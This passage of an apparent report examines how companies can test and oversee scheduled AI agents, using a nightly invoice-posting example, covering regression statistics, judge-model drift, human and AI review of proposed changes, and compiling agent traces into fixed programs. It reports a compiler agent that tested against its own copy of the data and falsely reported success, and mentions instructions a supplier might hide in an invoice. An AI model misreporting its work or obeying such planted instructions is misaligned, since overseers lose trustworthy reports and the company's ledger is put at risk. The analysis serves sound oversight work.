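The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. For a fall from 95% to 90%:

n = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.05² ≈ 435

| Fall in success rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 93% to 71% | 47 |
| 95% to 85% | 141 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 |
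| 99% to 98% | 2,319 |

At one run a night, 435 runs of the new version would take more than 14 months, about as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available. The company therefore has to run the tests in bulk on stored inputs from past nights. It should use as many different nights as it can, because 435 runs on one night's invoices would show little about how the agent handles others.

The company needs far fewer runs if it compares individual invoices. In the earlier example, the agent lists the €1,012 invoice in 27% of runs. If an update reduced this to 5%, 43 runs of each version would be enough to detect the change. But the company would test all 15 difficult invoices, and 15 independent tests at the 5% significance level produce at least one false alarm 54% of the time. Dividing the significance level by 15 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less, but raises the number of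 runs to about 78 per version.

### Stopping early

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) looks for ways to make such tests cheaper. It opens with an agent that sends 93% of customers' requests to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after a silent model update. The paper calls this "not hypothetical" but names no company or date, so the story is an illustration rather than a recorded incident. A complex run on a leading model costs an estimated $5 to $15, so 435 runs would cost $2,175 to $6,525 for each version.

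The main way to reduce the number of runs is to use a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is clear enough. Suppose the invoice agent should succeed in 90% of runs, and the company wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 80%. Each success lowers a running score by 0.118, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.8. Each failure raises it by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.1. The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. These limits allow a 5% chance of failing an agent whose success rate is still 90% and a 10% chance of passing one whose rate has fallen to 80%.

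Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row to fail. Mixed results take about 54 runs on average, whether the true success rate is 90% or 80%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 102.

In Bhardwaj's experiment, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of 100. But the success rate was 100% for every model and task, so the test could always stop at the first opportunity. For an agent that sometimes fails, the reduction in runs would be closer to half.

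The method could still help the invoice company. A sequential test with 80% power to detect a fall from 95% to 90% needs 80 to 92 runs of the new version on average. This is far fewer than 435, partly because the test checks only for a fall, not for any change, and partly because it treats the old rate as known. The company can measure the old rate once and reuse it, as long as it tests each new version on the same nights.

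AgentAssay also has a third verdict, "inconclusive". If the required success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, so a person has to decide or order more runs. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the range narrows to 85–93%, and the agent passes.

Another technique turns each trace into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent. Bhardwaj reports that with about 20 runs, this test had a detection rate of 86%, compared with zero for counting successes. However, the success rate hadn't fallen, so counting had nothing to detect, and experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. A changed fingerprint also doesn't mean that the agent got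 worse. For example, it may be opening more delivery notes because the new model checks more thoroughly.

The largest reported saving, 100%, comes from using stored traces and making no new runs. This works for checking whether past runs broke a rule, but a new version has no traces until somebody runs it, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. A company looking for drift gets a new trace from the current agent every night, but can check it only after the agent has posted the invoices.

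### Regression alarms in practice

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tests a system that divides each run into steps, such as planning, choosing a tool and filling in its arguments. GPT-4o scores each step from 1 to 5, and the software traces a bad result back to the step that probably caused it. Of the 195 failing steps that people had marked in 150 runs, the system found 89%, compared with 41% for a check of the final answer alone. Part of this gap comes from the design of the comparison, because a check of the final answer never looks at the earlier steps.

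The researchers then simulated six kinds of update on three company jobs: customer service, data analysis and document processing. AgentEval flagged 94% of the real regressions (its recall), and 88% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The test covered only 18 combinations of update and job, so one or two different results would have changed these figures noticeably.

In a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, AgentEval raised 23 regression alarms. The teams judged eight genuine, 12 borderline and three false. Guo and colleagues count all 23 as detected regressions, but precision was 35% if only the genuine ones count and 87% if the borderline ones do too. Nobody counted the regressions AgentEval missed, so its recall is unknown.

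Two of the pilot's cases are relevant to scheduled agents. After a provider updated its model, the data analysis agent began writing worse database queries, and AgentEval traced the problem to the steps that wrote them. In the other, a team's own change improved document processing by two percentage points on average but made it 11 points worse on long documents, a loss that only a separate set of unusual test cases revealed.

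Setting up AgentEval for a new job takes about 20 to 30 hours. Průcha and colleagues built their fixed invoice robot in four hours, so thorough testing can take much more time than the agent saved during setup.

### Gates for updates

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that an update should have to pass such tests before it reaches a working job. The company first writes a "production contract" with measurable limits. It then groups the tests by risk and sets a limit for each group, so that an improvement in one can't hide a loss in another. If an update misses any limit, the gate blocks it until a person has reviewed it. A contract for the invoice job might look like this:

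| Risk | Test cases | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | Invoices from the wrong supplier, in the wrong currency or more than 1% over the order | The agent posts none |
| Late payment | Routine invoices that pass the script's three tests | The agent posts at least 99.5% |
| Bad judgement | Part deliveries and missing order numbers | At least 95% of decisions match the accountant's |
| Missing information | The exceptions email | It names every listed invoice |

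A trial of the idea covered seven Claude models and 25 programming prompts, with each prompt run by hand three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from model to model, while output for tasks that required a strict data format changed more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in unrequested information, which could break a program that reads it.

One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect a silent change at the provider, but with so few runs it could also have been chance. They chose their limits by intuition and describe finding better ones as an open problem. The small number of runs is an equally serious weakness, because five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 45% and so can't establish that a model never produces a security fault.

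A gate works best when the company controls when changes happen, as it can with a pinned model and its own harness. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompts or the documents behind them change. However, the owner of a hosted job may not know about a change.

Testing on a schedule avoids that problem. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* describes a setup that runs tests whenever somebody edits the agent's configuration and every night at 02:00. Each run installs Claude Code without specifying a version, so the tests include recent changes to the harness. The invoice company could run a short golden test at 01:00 and start the real job only if the agent passes.

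A short test catches only large changes. If an update made the agent fail 10% of its runs, ten test runs would all pass 35% of the time. A nightly test at the 5% significance level would also raise about 18 false alarms a year, even if the agent never changed.

### When the judge changes

Ordinary code can compare ledger entries, but it can't check whether the reasons in the exceptions email make sense. A company may use another model to judge them, as AgentEval does, but that model can change as well.

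In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), older and newer versions of Claude Opus and Gemini reviewed the same scientific papers. From the older version to the newer, the share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points for Claude and 53 for Gemini. Repeating the review with the same version changed the verdict on five papers at most. A company that used one of these models to grade its agent, then switched to the newer version, would have seen the agent's scores fall sharply even though its work was the same.

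Newer judges aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three pairs of open models score research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the old one. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The right response depends on what has changed:

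- If all scores moved up or down together, the company can adjust the pass mark.
- If the ranking changed, it has to score the old runs again with the new judge.
- If nearly all scores are the same, it shouldn't use the new judge for this job.

Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on known examples are enough to tell which of these applies. A stronger judge isn't always more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that, in a series of Qwen models, only the step from the smallest to the next brought a robust improvement, and that newer releases of a commercial model brought none.

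A company can watch for silent changes in a judge by having it score the same few examples repeatedly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) did this with 12 essays at the start, middle and end of its data collection. The results refuted the study's prediction of silent drift, but rescoring the essays revealed that one provider had withdrawn a model partway through.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses 200 old answers that people have already scored. The judge scores one of them after every few new answers. The agent can't affect the old answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 trials on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. But detection typically took about 500 new answers, which would take more than a month at 15 exceptions a night.

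Li also tested the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after each new result. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed. Li's own test, which allows for repeated checking, did so in only 3%. A company that runs golden tests every night needs this kind of significance test too.

Pinning the judge to one model version helps until the provider retires that version. AgentEval's main judge is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will retire in January. Anyone who uses that judge will have to choose another and rescore the old golden runs with it before comparing them with new runs.

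### What the stored nights leave out

Golden inputs go out of date. Invoices from 2025 have that year's layouts, suppliers and tax rates, so an agent may handle all of them correctly and still misread a layout that a supplier introduced last month. The approved answers also go out of date. Once the accountants adopt a rule for part deliveries, any stored answer that lists invoices for part deliveries as exceptions is wrong.

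The company therefore has to add recent nights and revise old answers. An accountant should approve each revision, because saving the new version's output without review would make its mistakes the standard for later tests. If the company keeps some of the old nights, it can still compare each version with earlier versions.

A golden test also can't detect a problem that none of its cases triggers, which is how the Claude Code bug in idle sessions got past Anthropic's tests. Chawla and Koul measured this limit by adding 192 small faults to their repaired tools, one at a time. Their tests caught 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 were undetectable by any test built from the same recordings, in some cases because the recorded input never reached the faulty line. The other 31 changed only details that the tests are designed to ignore.

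If a type of invoice arrives on only one night a year, ten randomly chosen nights have about a 3% chance of including it. The company should add rare cases by hand, such as year-end corrections and invoices in foreign currencies. It can create more by altering stored invoices in ways that have a known effect, as in a metamorphic test. But it has to count these results separately, because an agent's success rate on hand-picked unusual cases doesn't predict its success rate on an ordinary night.

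The golden runs will still miss some cases. If a supplier sends its first credit note next March, the agent will probably handle one for the first time in a live run at 02:00, with access to the real ledger.

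## Does reviewing each run's changes restore control?

The company can take away the agent's access to the ledger, so that the agent only proposes entries and a person or a program inspects them before they take effect. An accountant can look at that first credit note in the morning and reject the agent's proposed entry for it. Programmers call a display of changes a diff, short for "difference", and they call this kind of checking diff-based review.

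### Three things called a diff

The owner of a scheduled job may use the word for three different comparisons.

| Comparison | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger now and the ledger after the run's proposed changes | Every entry the agent wants to make, with its order and amount | Invoices the agent never opened |
| Tonight's output and last night's | A sudden change in the number of postings, exceptions or suppliers | An error that occurs every night |
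| The old prompt and the new one | Who changed the instructions, when and how | What the new wording will do, and any change the provider makes |

Comparing one night's output with the next works best for jobs whose output should barely change, such as updating a price list. Nearly all the invoices are new each night, so the company has to compare totals instead, as it does when looking for drift. But only a review of the proposed changes can stop an individual invoice from being posted wrongly.

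### Propose, then apply

For the invoice job, a review of proposed changes could work like this:

1. The agent reads the invoices, orders and ledger through an account that can't write to any of them. Its only other tool adds a line to a list.
2. Ordinary code tests the list against the postconditions, which can now prevent a wrong posting as well as detect one.
3. An accountant approves or rejects the lines.
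4. A separate program with write access applies the approved lines and nothing else.

Two lines of the list might read:

```
{"action": "post", "invoice": "881", "order": "4471", "amount": 1012.00, "rule": "none"}
{"action": "list", "invoice": "882", "reason": "no such order"}
```

The program in step 4 also has to check that nothing relevant has changed since the agent read the data. For example, a colleague may cancel order 4471 at 08:15, before the accountant approves invoice 881 at 08:30.

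GitHub built its Agentic Workflows around this pattern. As GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains, the user lists the kinds of change a workflow may request and can limit the number of each, for example to one new issue per run. When the agent calls `create_issue`, the tool only records a request, and a separate job with permission to write issues carries it out. One request can depend on another, so in the invoice job, the email could be held until the postings had succeeded. However, GitHub doesn't undo completed changes if a later one fails.

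Separating the request from the change doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the change. GitHub's software can create a requested issue without asking a person. Code changes normally arrive as a pull request, a proposal that someone can inspect before merging it into the project's main version. When GitHub announced the product in February 2026, it promised that "pull requests are never merged automatically, and humans must always review and approve". The documentation now describes an experimental setting, off by default, that lets a workflow merge a pull request once it passes certain policy checks. Human approval therefore depends on the project's settings.

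During the research preview of Claude Code's scheduled tasks, Anthropic by default let Claude push changes only to branches (separate lines of work within a project) whose names began with `claude/`, so the main version stayed the same until somebody merged them. But Claude did not ask for approval during a run and could use every tool of a connected service, including those that write data. A branch restriction would protect the invoice company's program files but not its ledger or mailbox. OpenAI's Codex automations also run without asking for approval where the organisation's policy allows it, although they can work in a separate copy of the project.

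Limits on what an agent can write also contain the harm if a supplier hides instructions for it in an invoice.

### What the proposed changes don't show

A list of proposed changes doesn't show what the agent skipped. If it skips 40 of 200 invoices, the accountant sees 160 correct entries and may approve them all, so the postconditions have to detect the missing invoices.

An agent can also propose a correct change for the wrong reason. Suppose it proposes to post a €500 bill against a €1,000 order, and half the goods have arrived. The agent never opened the delivery note and accepted the bill because the supplier's earlier invoices had been reliable. The accountant approves the posting because it is correct, and the next week the agent accepts a bill for goods that never came, for the same reason. GitHub's *About automation rationale and approvals* describes a feature that records a reason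 beside each change an automation makes to an issue's labels, type and similar details. Like the reasons in the decision log, these reasons give the reviewer something to check but don't prove how the agent decided.

Finally, reviewers can't take back an action that has already reached someone outside the company. If the agent emails a supplier at 02:10 to dispute an invoice, rejecting the ledger entry at 08:30 won't unsend the message. Emails therefore have to wait on the review list too, and the agent must have no other way to send them.

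### How well people review

Psychologists who study how people supervise machines use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for other evidence. People are also worse at detecting errors when errors are rarer and when they have been watching longer, according to the research summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

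*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a programming agent, giving 36 people six tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks despite a defect in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

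A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. It was also easier to stay alert in the experiment than it would be when reviewing a ledger, because two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong. An accountant might read hundreds of correct postings before reaching an error.

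A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work. Participants missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

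*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by other agents for 23%, and visible human involvement in 16%. The true share of human review is probably higher, because someone who reads a change and merges it without comment leaves no recorded review.

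The figure is similarly low for human programmers' work. In projects that had pull requests from both, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human programmers'. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% of those on human programmers' pull requests.

Programmers describe themselves as stricter than these records suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 61% of whom said they demand more evidence for AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change, while 19% would block a person's. The survey measures intentions, but the paper also cites an experiment in which 385 developers judged proposed changes. Labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect,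 while more complex code led developers to accept more wrong changes.

Studies also disagree on whether agents' pull requests are accepted more or less often than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) attributes this partly to researchers selecting different agents and projects from the same dataset. An acceptance rate wouldn't show whether review restores control anyway, because it doesn't measure whether reviewers noticed the errors.

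### A second model as reviewer

A model can read 200 postings in minutes, without the boredom that affects human reviewers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested current Claude models as reviewers of 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used kit for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong. The reviewing model could read the code and run its own tests.

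| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 37 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 26 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

Even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong changes. The models may be better than this suggests, because the original request may not have required what the strict test checks for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Across all the settings, reviewers named the defect in their comments in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change. A company that uses a model as reviewer should therefore read its comments as well as its verdict.

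As with majority votes, shared errors limit what a second reviewer adds. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong changes and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of these were the same. Together they caught 34 of 55. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about

55 × (1 − 26/55 × 28/55) ≈ 42

Some defects are simply harder for any reviewer to find, which accounts for part of this overlap. Models may also share training data and habits. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in models that judge which of two answers is better. They convert a group of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

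effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Ten judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.206 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

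Using a second model from another company might not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different providers as between Google's own. Song found some benefit in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which tested reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models.

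AI products often review their own agents' work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review, and 84% had a review from the product that wrote the change. The automatic security check in GitHub's *Threat Detection* also uses the same AI engine as the main workflow by default. Using both human and automated reviewers doesn't guarantee that errors are caught, since both missed the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning.

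For the invoice job, a second model would also read the same vague prompt and might well accept the same €12.

### The review load

Suppose the agent handles all 200 invoices, proposes a posting for each, and gets one in 1,000 wrong:

wrong postings per year = 200 × 365 × 0.001 = 73

A reviewer who reads every posting and catches 70% of the errors misses about 22 a year. At the 39% catch rate that Dissanayake and colleagues measured, the reviewer would miss about 44. If each posting takes 30 seconds to read, the review takes 100 minutes a night, or 608 hours a year, which is about 12 hours for every error caught at the 70% rate. On average, the postings contain one error every five nights.

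According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, manual approval creates bottlenecks and so defeats the purpose of automation. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

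The company can reduce the reviewer's workload by having them read only some of the postings. Suppose 15 postings a night are exceptions, such as unusual amounts or missing order numbers, and over a year these contain 44 of the 73 errors. Another five a night are for large sums, averaging €20,000, and contain two errors a year. The other 180 a night contain the remaining 27. Invoices outside the large-sum group average €500, and the reviewer still catches 70% of the errors in the postings they read.

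| What the reviewer reads | Postings per night | Hours per year | Wrong postings left | Value of those postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 73 | €75,500 |
| Exceptions | 15 | 46 | 42 | €60,100 |
| Exceptions and large sums | 20 | 61 | 41 | €32,100 |
| The same, plus 10 others at random | 30 | 91 | 40 | €31,600 |
| Everything | 200 | 608 | 22 | €22,650 |

Reading only the exceptions and the large sums takes a tenth as long as a full review but achieves about four fifths of the reduction in value at risk. Most of that reduction comes from checking the five large invoices, although this hardly changes the number of errors.

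The random sample is meant to detect drift among the postings that nobody else reads, though in the table it catches only one more error a year. If an update made the agent mishandle three of those 180 postings every night, the sample would reveal the problem after about nine nights on average. Without the sample, the errors could continue until a supplier complained.

The savings depend on finding the right exceptions. In July, GitHub (2026) introduced a feature that has agents rate their confidence in each change they make to an issue. The software applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the rest for approval. That suits labels on a task list, but an agent that misreads totals that exclude tax may be confident every time. For the ledger, ordinary code should select the exceptions, such as every posting that fails one of the script's three tests, names no approved rule or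 involves a new supplier.

An agent's accuracy also doesn't determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

### When review costs more than the agent saves

Leaving aside the price of the model, review makes the agent a net loss when

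time spent reviewing + time spent correcting > time the agent saves

The company's existing script settles 185 of the 200 invoices. If an accountant needs four minutes for each of the other 15, settling them takes an hour a night. If an agent handled all 200, reading every posting would take the accountant 100 minutes, so the company would do better to keep the script and settle the exceptions by hand.

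An agent that works only on the 15 exceptions is more likely to save time. If the accountant can check each proposal in two minutes, the company saves half an hour a night, less the time for corrections. But the check may be that quick because it misses errors, as seems to have happened with the programmers who missed silent defects. If the accountant has to open the invoice, the order and the delivery note to check a proposal properly, the review takes about as long as settling the case by hand, so the agent saves no time.

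## Can the agent write the script instead of replacing it?

Reviewing an agent's proposals takes time every night because the agent works out the job afresh each time. The company could instead use a model once to write a fixed program, which an engineer and an accountant would review before the scheduler starts running it. The result is a compiled workflow, which calls a model only at declared points, if at all.

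The memory check that the Hermes agent wrote was a small example of an agent writing a script. For the invoice job, a programming agent could read the four-sentence prompt and write something close to the script the company already had. It would have to turn "small differences" into a number. If it writes `0.02`, the accountant can see the 2% tolerance and ask for 1% before the program posts anything.

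The model's output still varies when it writes a script, so two attempts may contain different tolerances. But the company can compare the attempts and keep one. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) says that compilation "does not remove nondeterminism; it localizes it". The finished script doesn't need the model that wrote it, so the provider can update or retire that model without changing the job.

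### Writing the program from past runs

If an agent has been doing the job, a model can write the program from records of its runs. The simplest method is to record one run and repeat it. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for scheduled tasks that records the agent's tool calls on the first run, replaces dates and earlier results with placeholders, and then repeats the calls without a model. In a test that fetched the weather and wrote it to a log, 100 repeats used the same tools in the same order. They averaged 0.9 seconds each, compared with 7.8 for the agent.

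The paper's title mentions 99% success, but the tests measured whether the steps repeated, not whether the results were right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing checks the output and that a poor first run becomes permanent. Their recordings also can't contain branches, so a recording of Monday's invoice run couldn't post one invoice and list the next.

A single run can also hide a mistake. In one of Sabouri and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to compare percentage growth, but in the example run it compared sums. Both methods gave the same answer on that example, so the grader accepted it. A model then turned the run into written instructions for later agents, and the instructions included the shortcut. Accuracy on that task fell to 67%, compared with 87% for an agent without the instructions. When the model had to plan first and also saw the general form of the request, it noticed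 the shortcut and wrote a correct program.

Sometimes the traces don't contain enough information to write a program. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a compiler that stops in such cases if the action is irreversible. It stopped on a task that changed a Spotify playlist because the logs didn't show whether the agent had added or removed songs. The invoice agent's traces similarly don't show an exact limit for small differences, so a compiler should get one from the accountants instead of choosing a number.

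### Three types of step

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows*, turn several successful traces into a graph, a plan in which each step names the steps that may follow it. Every step belongs to one of three types:

| Type | What the step does | What carries it out | How a program can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE | Calls a tool or calculates a value | Ordinary code | By looking at the system the step changed |
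| DECIDE | Picks from a list of options, gives a score or estimates a probability | A model built for short decisions | By comparing the answer with the permitted ones |
| GENERATE | Writes text or another open-ended value | A language model | Only by checking its format |

Ordinary software, called the engine, runs the graph. If a DECIDE step returns an option that isn't on its list, the run stops with an error. Text from a GENERATE step can never determine which step runs next.

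The compilation works like this:

1. An agent does the task on several examples, and the researchers keep the successful traces.
2. A second agent, the compiler, receives the traces, the rules for writing a graph, and a test environment that contains only those examples. Nobody describes the task to it.
3. The compiler writes the graph and the code for the EXECUTE steps.
4. It runs the graph in the test environment, compares the changes with those in the traces, and corrects its work until they match.

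The compiler can make the same mistakes in step 4 as any other agent. In an early experiment, it built its own copy of the data it had seen in the traces, tested its workflow on that copy and reported success. Another early workflow made every change correctly but never sent the call that marks the task as complete. The researchers added a rule against each mistake. A company should also run the final test itself, since agents often misreport what they have done.

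### The AppWorld test

AppWorld is a simulation of everyday apps that checks whether a task left the apps' data in the right state. García-Carrasco and colleagues used three tasks: following all artists of a given genre who have enough followers, moving one alarm and switching off the rest, and removing songs released before or after a given year. They compiled each workflow from 14 to 17 traces and tested it on ten new examples.

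| Task | Workflow solved | Agent solved | Workflow: model calls and average cost per run | Agent: model calls and average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1; $0.000023 | 9.3; $0.002247 |
| Alarms | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2; $0.000034 | 7.7; $0.001573 |
| Songs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0; $0 | 13.3; $0.004111 |

In total, the workflows solved 30 of 30 examples and the agent solved 29. At the median, a workflow run was 98 times cheaper and about 76 times faster, taking 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The difference in success means little, because the agent's one failure was an answer in the wrong form after it had set the alarms correctly. Also, 30 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 90%.

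The number of model calls depended on the request. The songs workflow can use ordinary code to read the year and the word "before" or "after". The artists workflow has a DECIDE step that matches the request to one of the genres in the app. The alarms workflow has two DECIDE steps, one to identify which alarm the user means and one to determine whether to move it earlier or later.

Most of the saving comes from writing the procedure once and reusing it. Putting all the traces into a prompt and having a model write a new program for each example also solved all 30, but it cost three times as much as the agent because the model had to reread the traces each time. Using a large language model for the DECIDE steps made the workflows seven times as expensive, but they still cost about one-twentieth as much as the agent.

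### When compiling pays for itself

Let C be the one-time cost of the traces and the compilation, a the cost of an agent run, and r the cost of a workflow run. After n runs, the agent has cost a × n and the workflow has cost C + r × n. The two are equal when

C + r × n = a × n

n = C / (a − r)

| Task | C | a − r | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | $0.110 | $0.002224 | 50 |
| Alarms | $0.063 | $0.001539 | 41 |
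| Songs | $0.126 | $0.004111 | 31 |

A nightly job would break even within about seven weeks. But C includes only the cost of model use, and a person should also review the program. Three hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour would add $180 to C. The songs workflow would then need almost 44,000 runs to break even, or 120 years of nightly runs. An invoice agent would probably cost more to run than these small tasks. At $5 a run, the low end of Bhardwaj's estimate for a complex run, the script would recover the $180 in 36 nights.

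Reducing review time can matter more than the cost of the model. Reading all 200 of the agent's postings takes 100 minutes a night. If a reviewed program lets the accountant stop reading the routine ones, the time saved will exceed the three hours within a few nights.

### What one trace leaves out

With one trace, the artists workflow still solved all ten new examples, but the alarms workflow solved four and the songs workflow two. A single trace shows one alarm, one direction and one way of comparing years, so the compiler treated them as fixed parts of the procedure. With three traces, all three workflows solved all ten examples.

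The researchers also compiled each task three times from the same traces. The nine graphs had between 13 and 20 steps, and some used a DECIDE step where others used code, but all nine solved every example. Ten examples per task may be too few to show where the graphs' results differ. A company that compiles the invoice job twice should therefore compare the two programs and ask the accountants about any rule that differs.

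Every request wording in the test had also appeared in the traces, so only the users, data and dates were new. This matters less for a scheduled job, whose prompt is the same every night. More seriously, the simulated apps kept their data formats, so the test didn't cover the kind of change that breaks scripts. The study also used only one benchmark. It didn't compare compiled workflows with hand-written scripts, so it can't show whether they are better than what a programmer would have written, such as the script the invoice company already has.

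### Checks before the program goes live

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, start from a written specification instead of traces. A model writes short functions that fit into tested templates, and each program then has to pass four checks:

1. A security scan looks for dangerous code.
2. A syntax check looks for malformed code and mismatched types of data.
3. A trial run in an isolated environment shows whether the program finishes and handles errors.
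4. An accuracy check compares its output with known answers.

On 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its arguments, 384 programs passed. The other 16 passed the first three checks and failed only the fourth, which tests accuracy. Without that check, they would have run without an error and returned wrong values. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, and asking a model directly took 552 per request, so the program used fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests (9,600 / 552).

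The researchers' second test is closer to the invoice job. They extracted information from 5,680 invoices that had many different layouts and poorly recognized text. Fixed text patterns got 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, right. A compiled program that called a model to read the fields got 80.0%, the same as giving the whole invoice to a model. On individual invoice lines, the compiled program got 80.4%, compared with 74.5% for giving the whole invoice to a model.

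If the company's invoices arrive as scans, a program without a model would therefore perform badly. But 80% accuracy is too low to post invoices unchecked, since one field in five is wrong. The program still has to compare each invoice's total with the order and list any that don't match. The study didn't measure whether the model's accuracy on invoices changes over months of use, so the company also has to monitor the model calls.

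The table compares the average or median run in four studies. None of the figures include human review.

| Study | Task | With a model running the task | With a fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Three app tasks | $0.0023; 46 seconds | $0.00002; 0.6 seconds |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 120 data analysis requests | 23,138 input tokens; 4.4 seconds | 321 input tokens; 1.5 seconds |
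| Trooskens and colleagues | 400 function calls | 552 tokens; 2 seconds | No tokens; 0.005 seconds |
| Wang and colleagues | Weather log | 7.8 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

### Eight months in production

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of problem and needs a person's approval before it changes anything. If a solution keeps working, the system turns it into a fixed program in two stages.

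| Stage | Tokens per run | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10,000 to 50,000 | Nothing; every new problem starts here |
| Hybrid: fixed steps, with a model only to interpret, classify or summarise | 1,000 to 5,000 | At least 10 successful runs, with the same actions in 90% of them and no safety violations |
| Fixed program | None | At least 50 successful hybrid runs, 99% consistent classifications, tests without the model, and human review of the logic |

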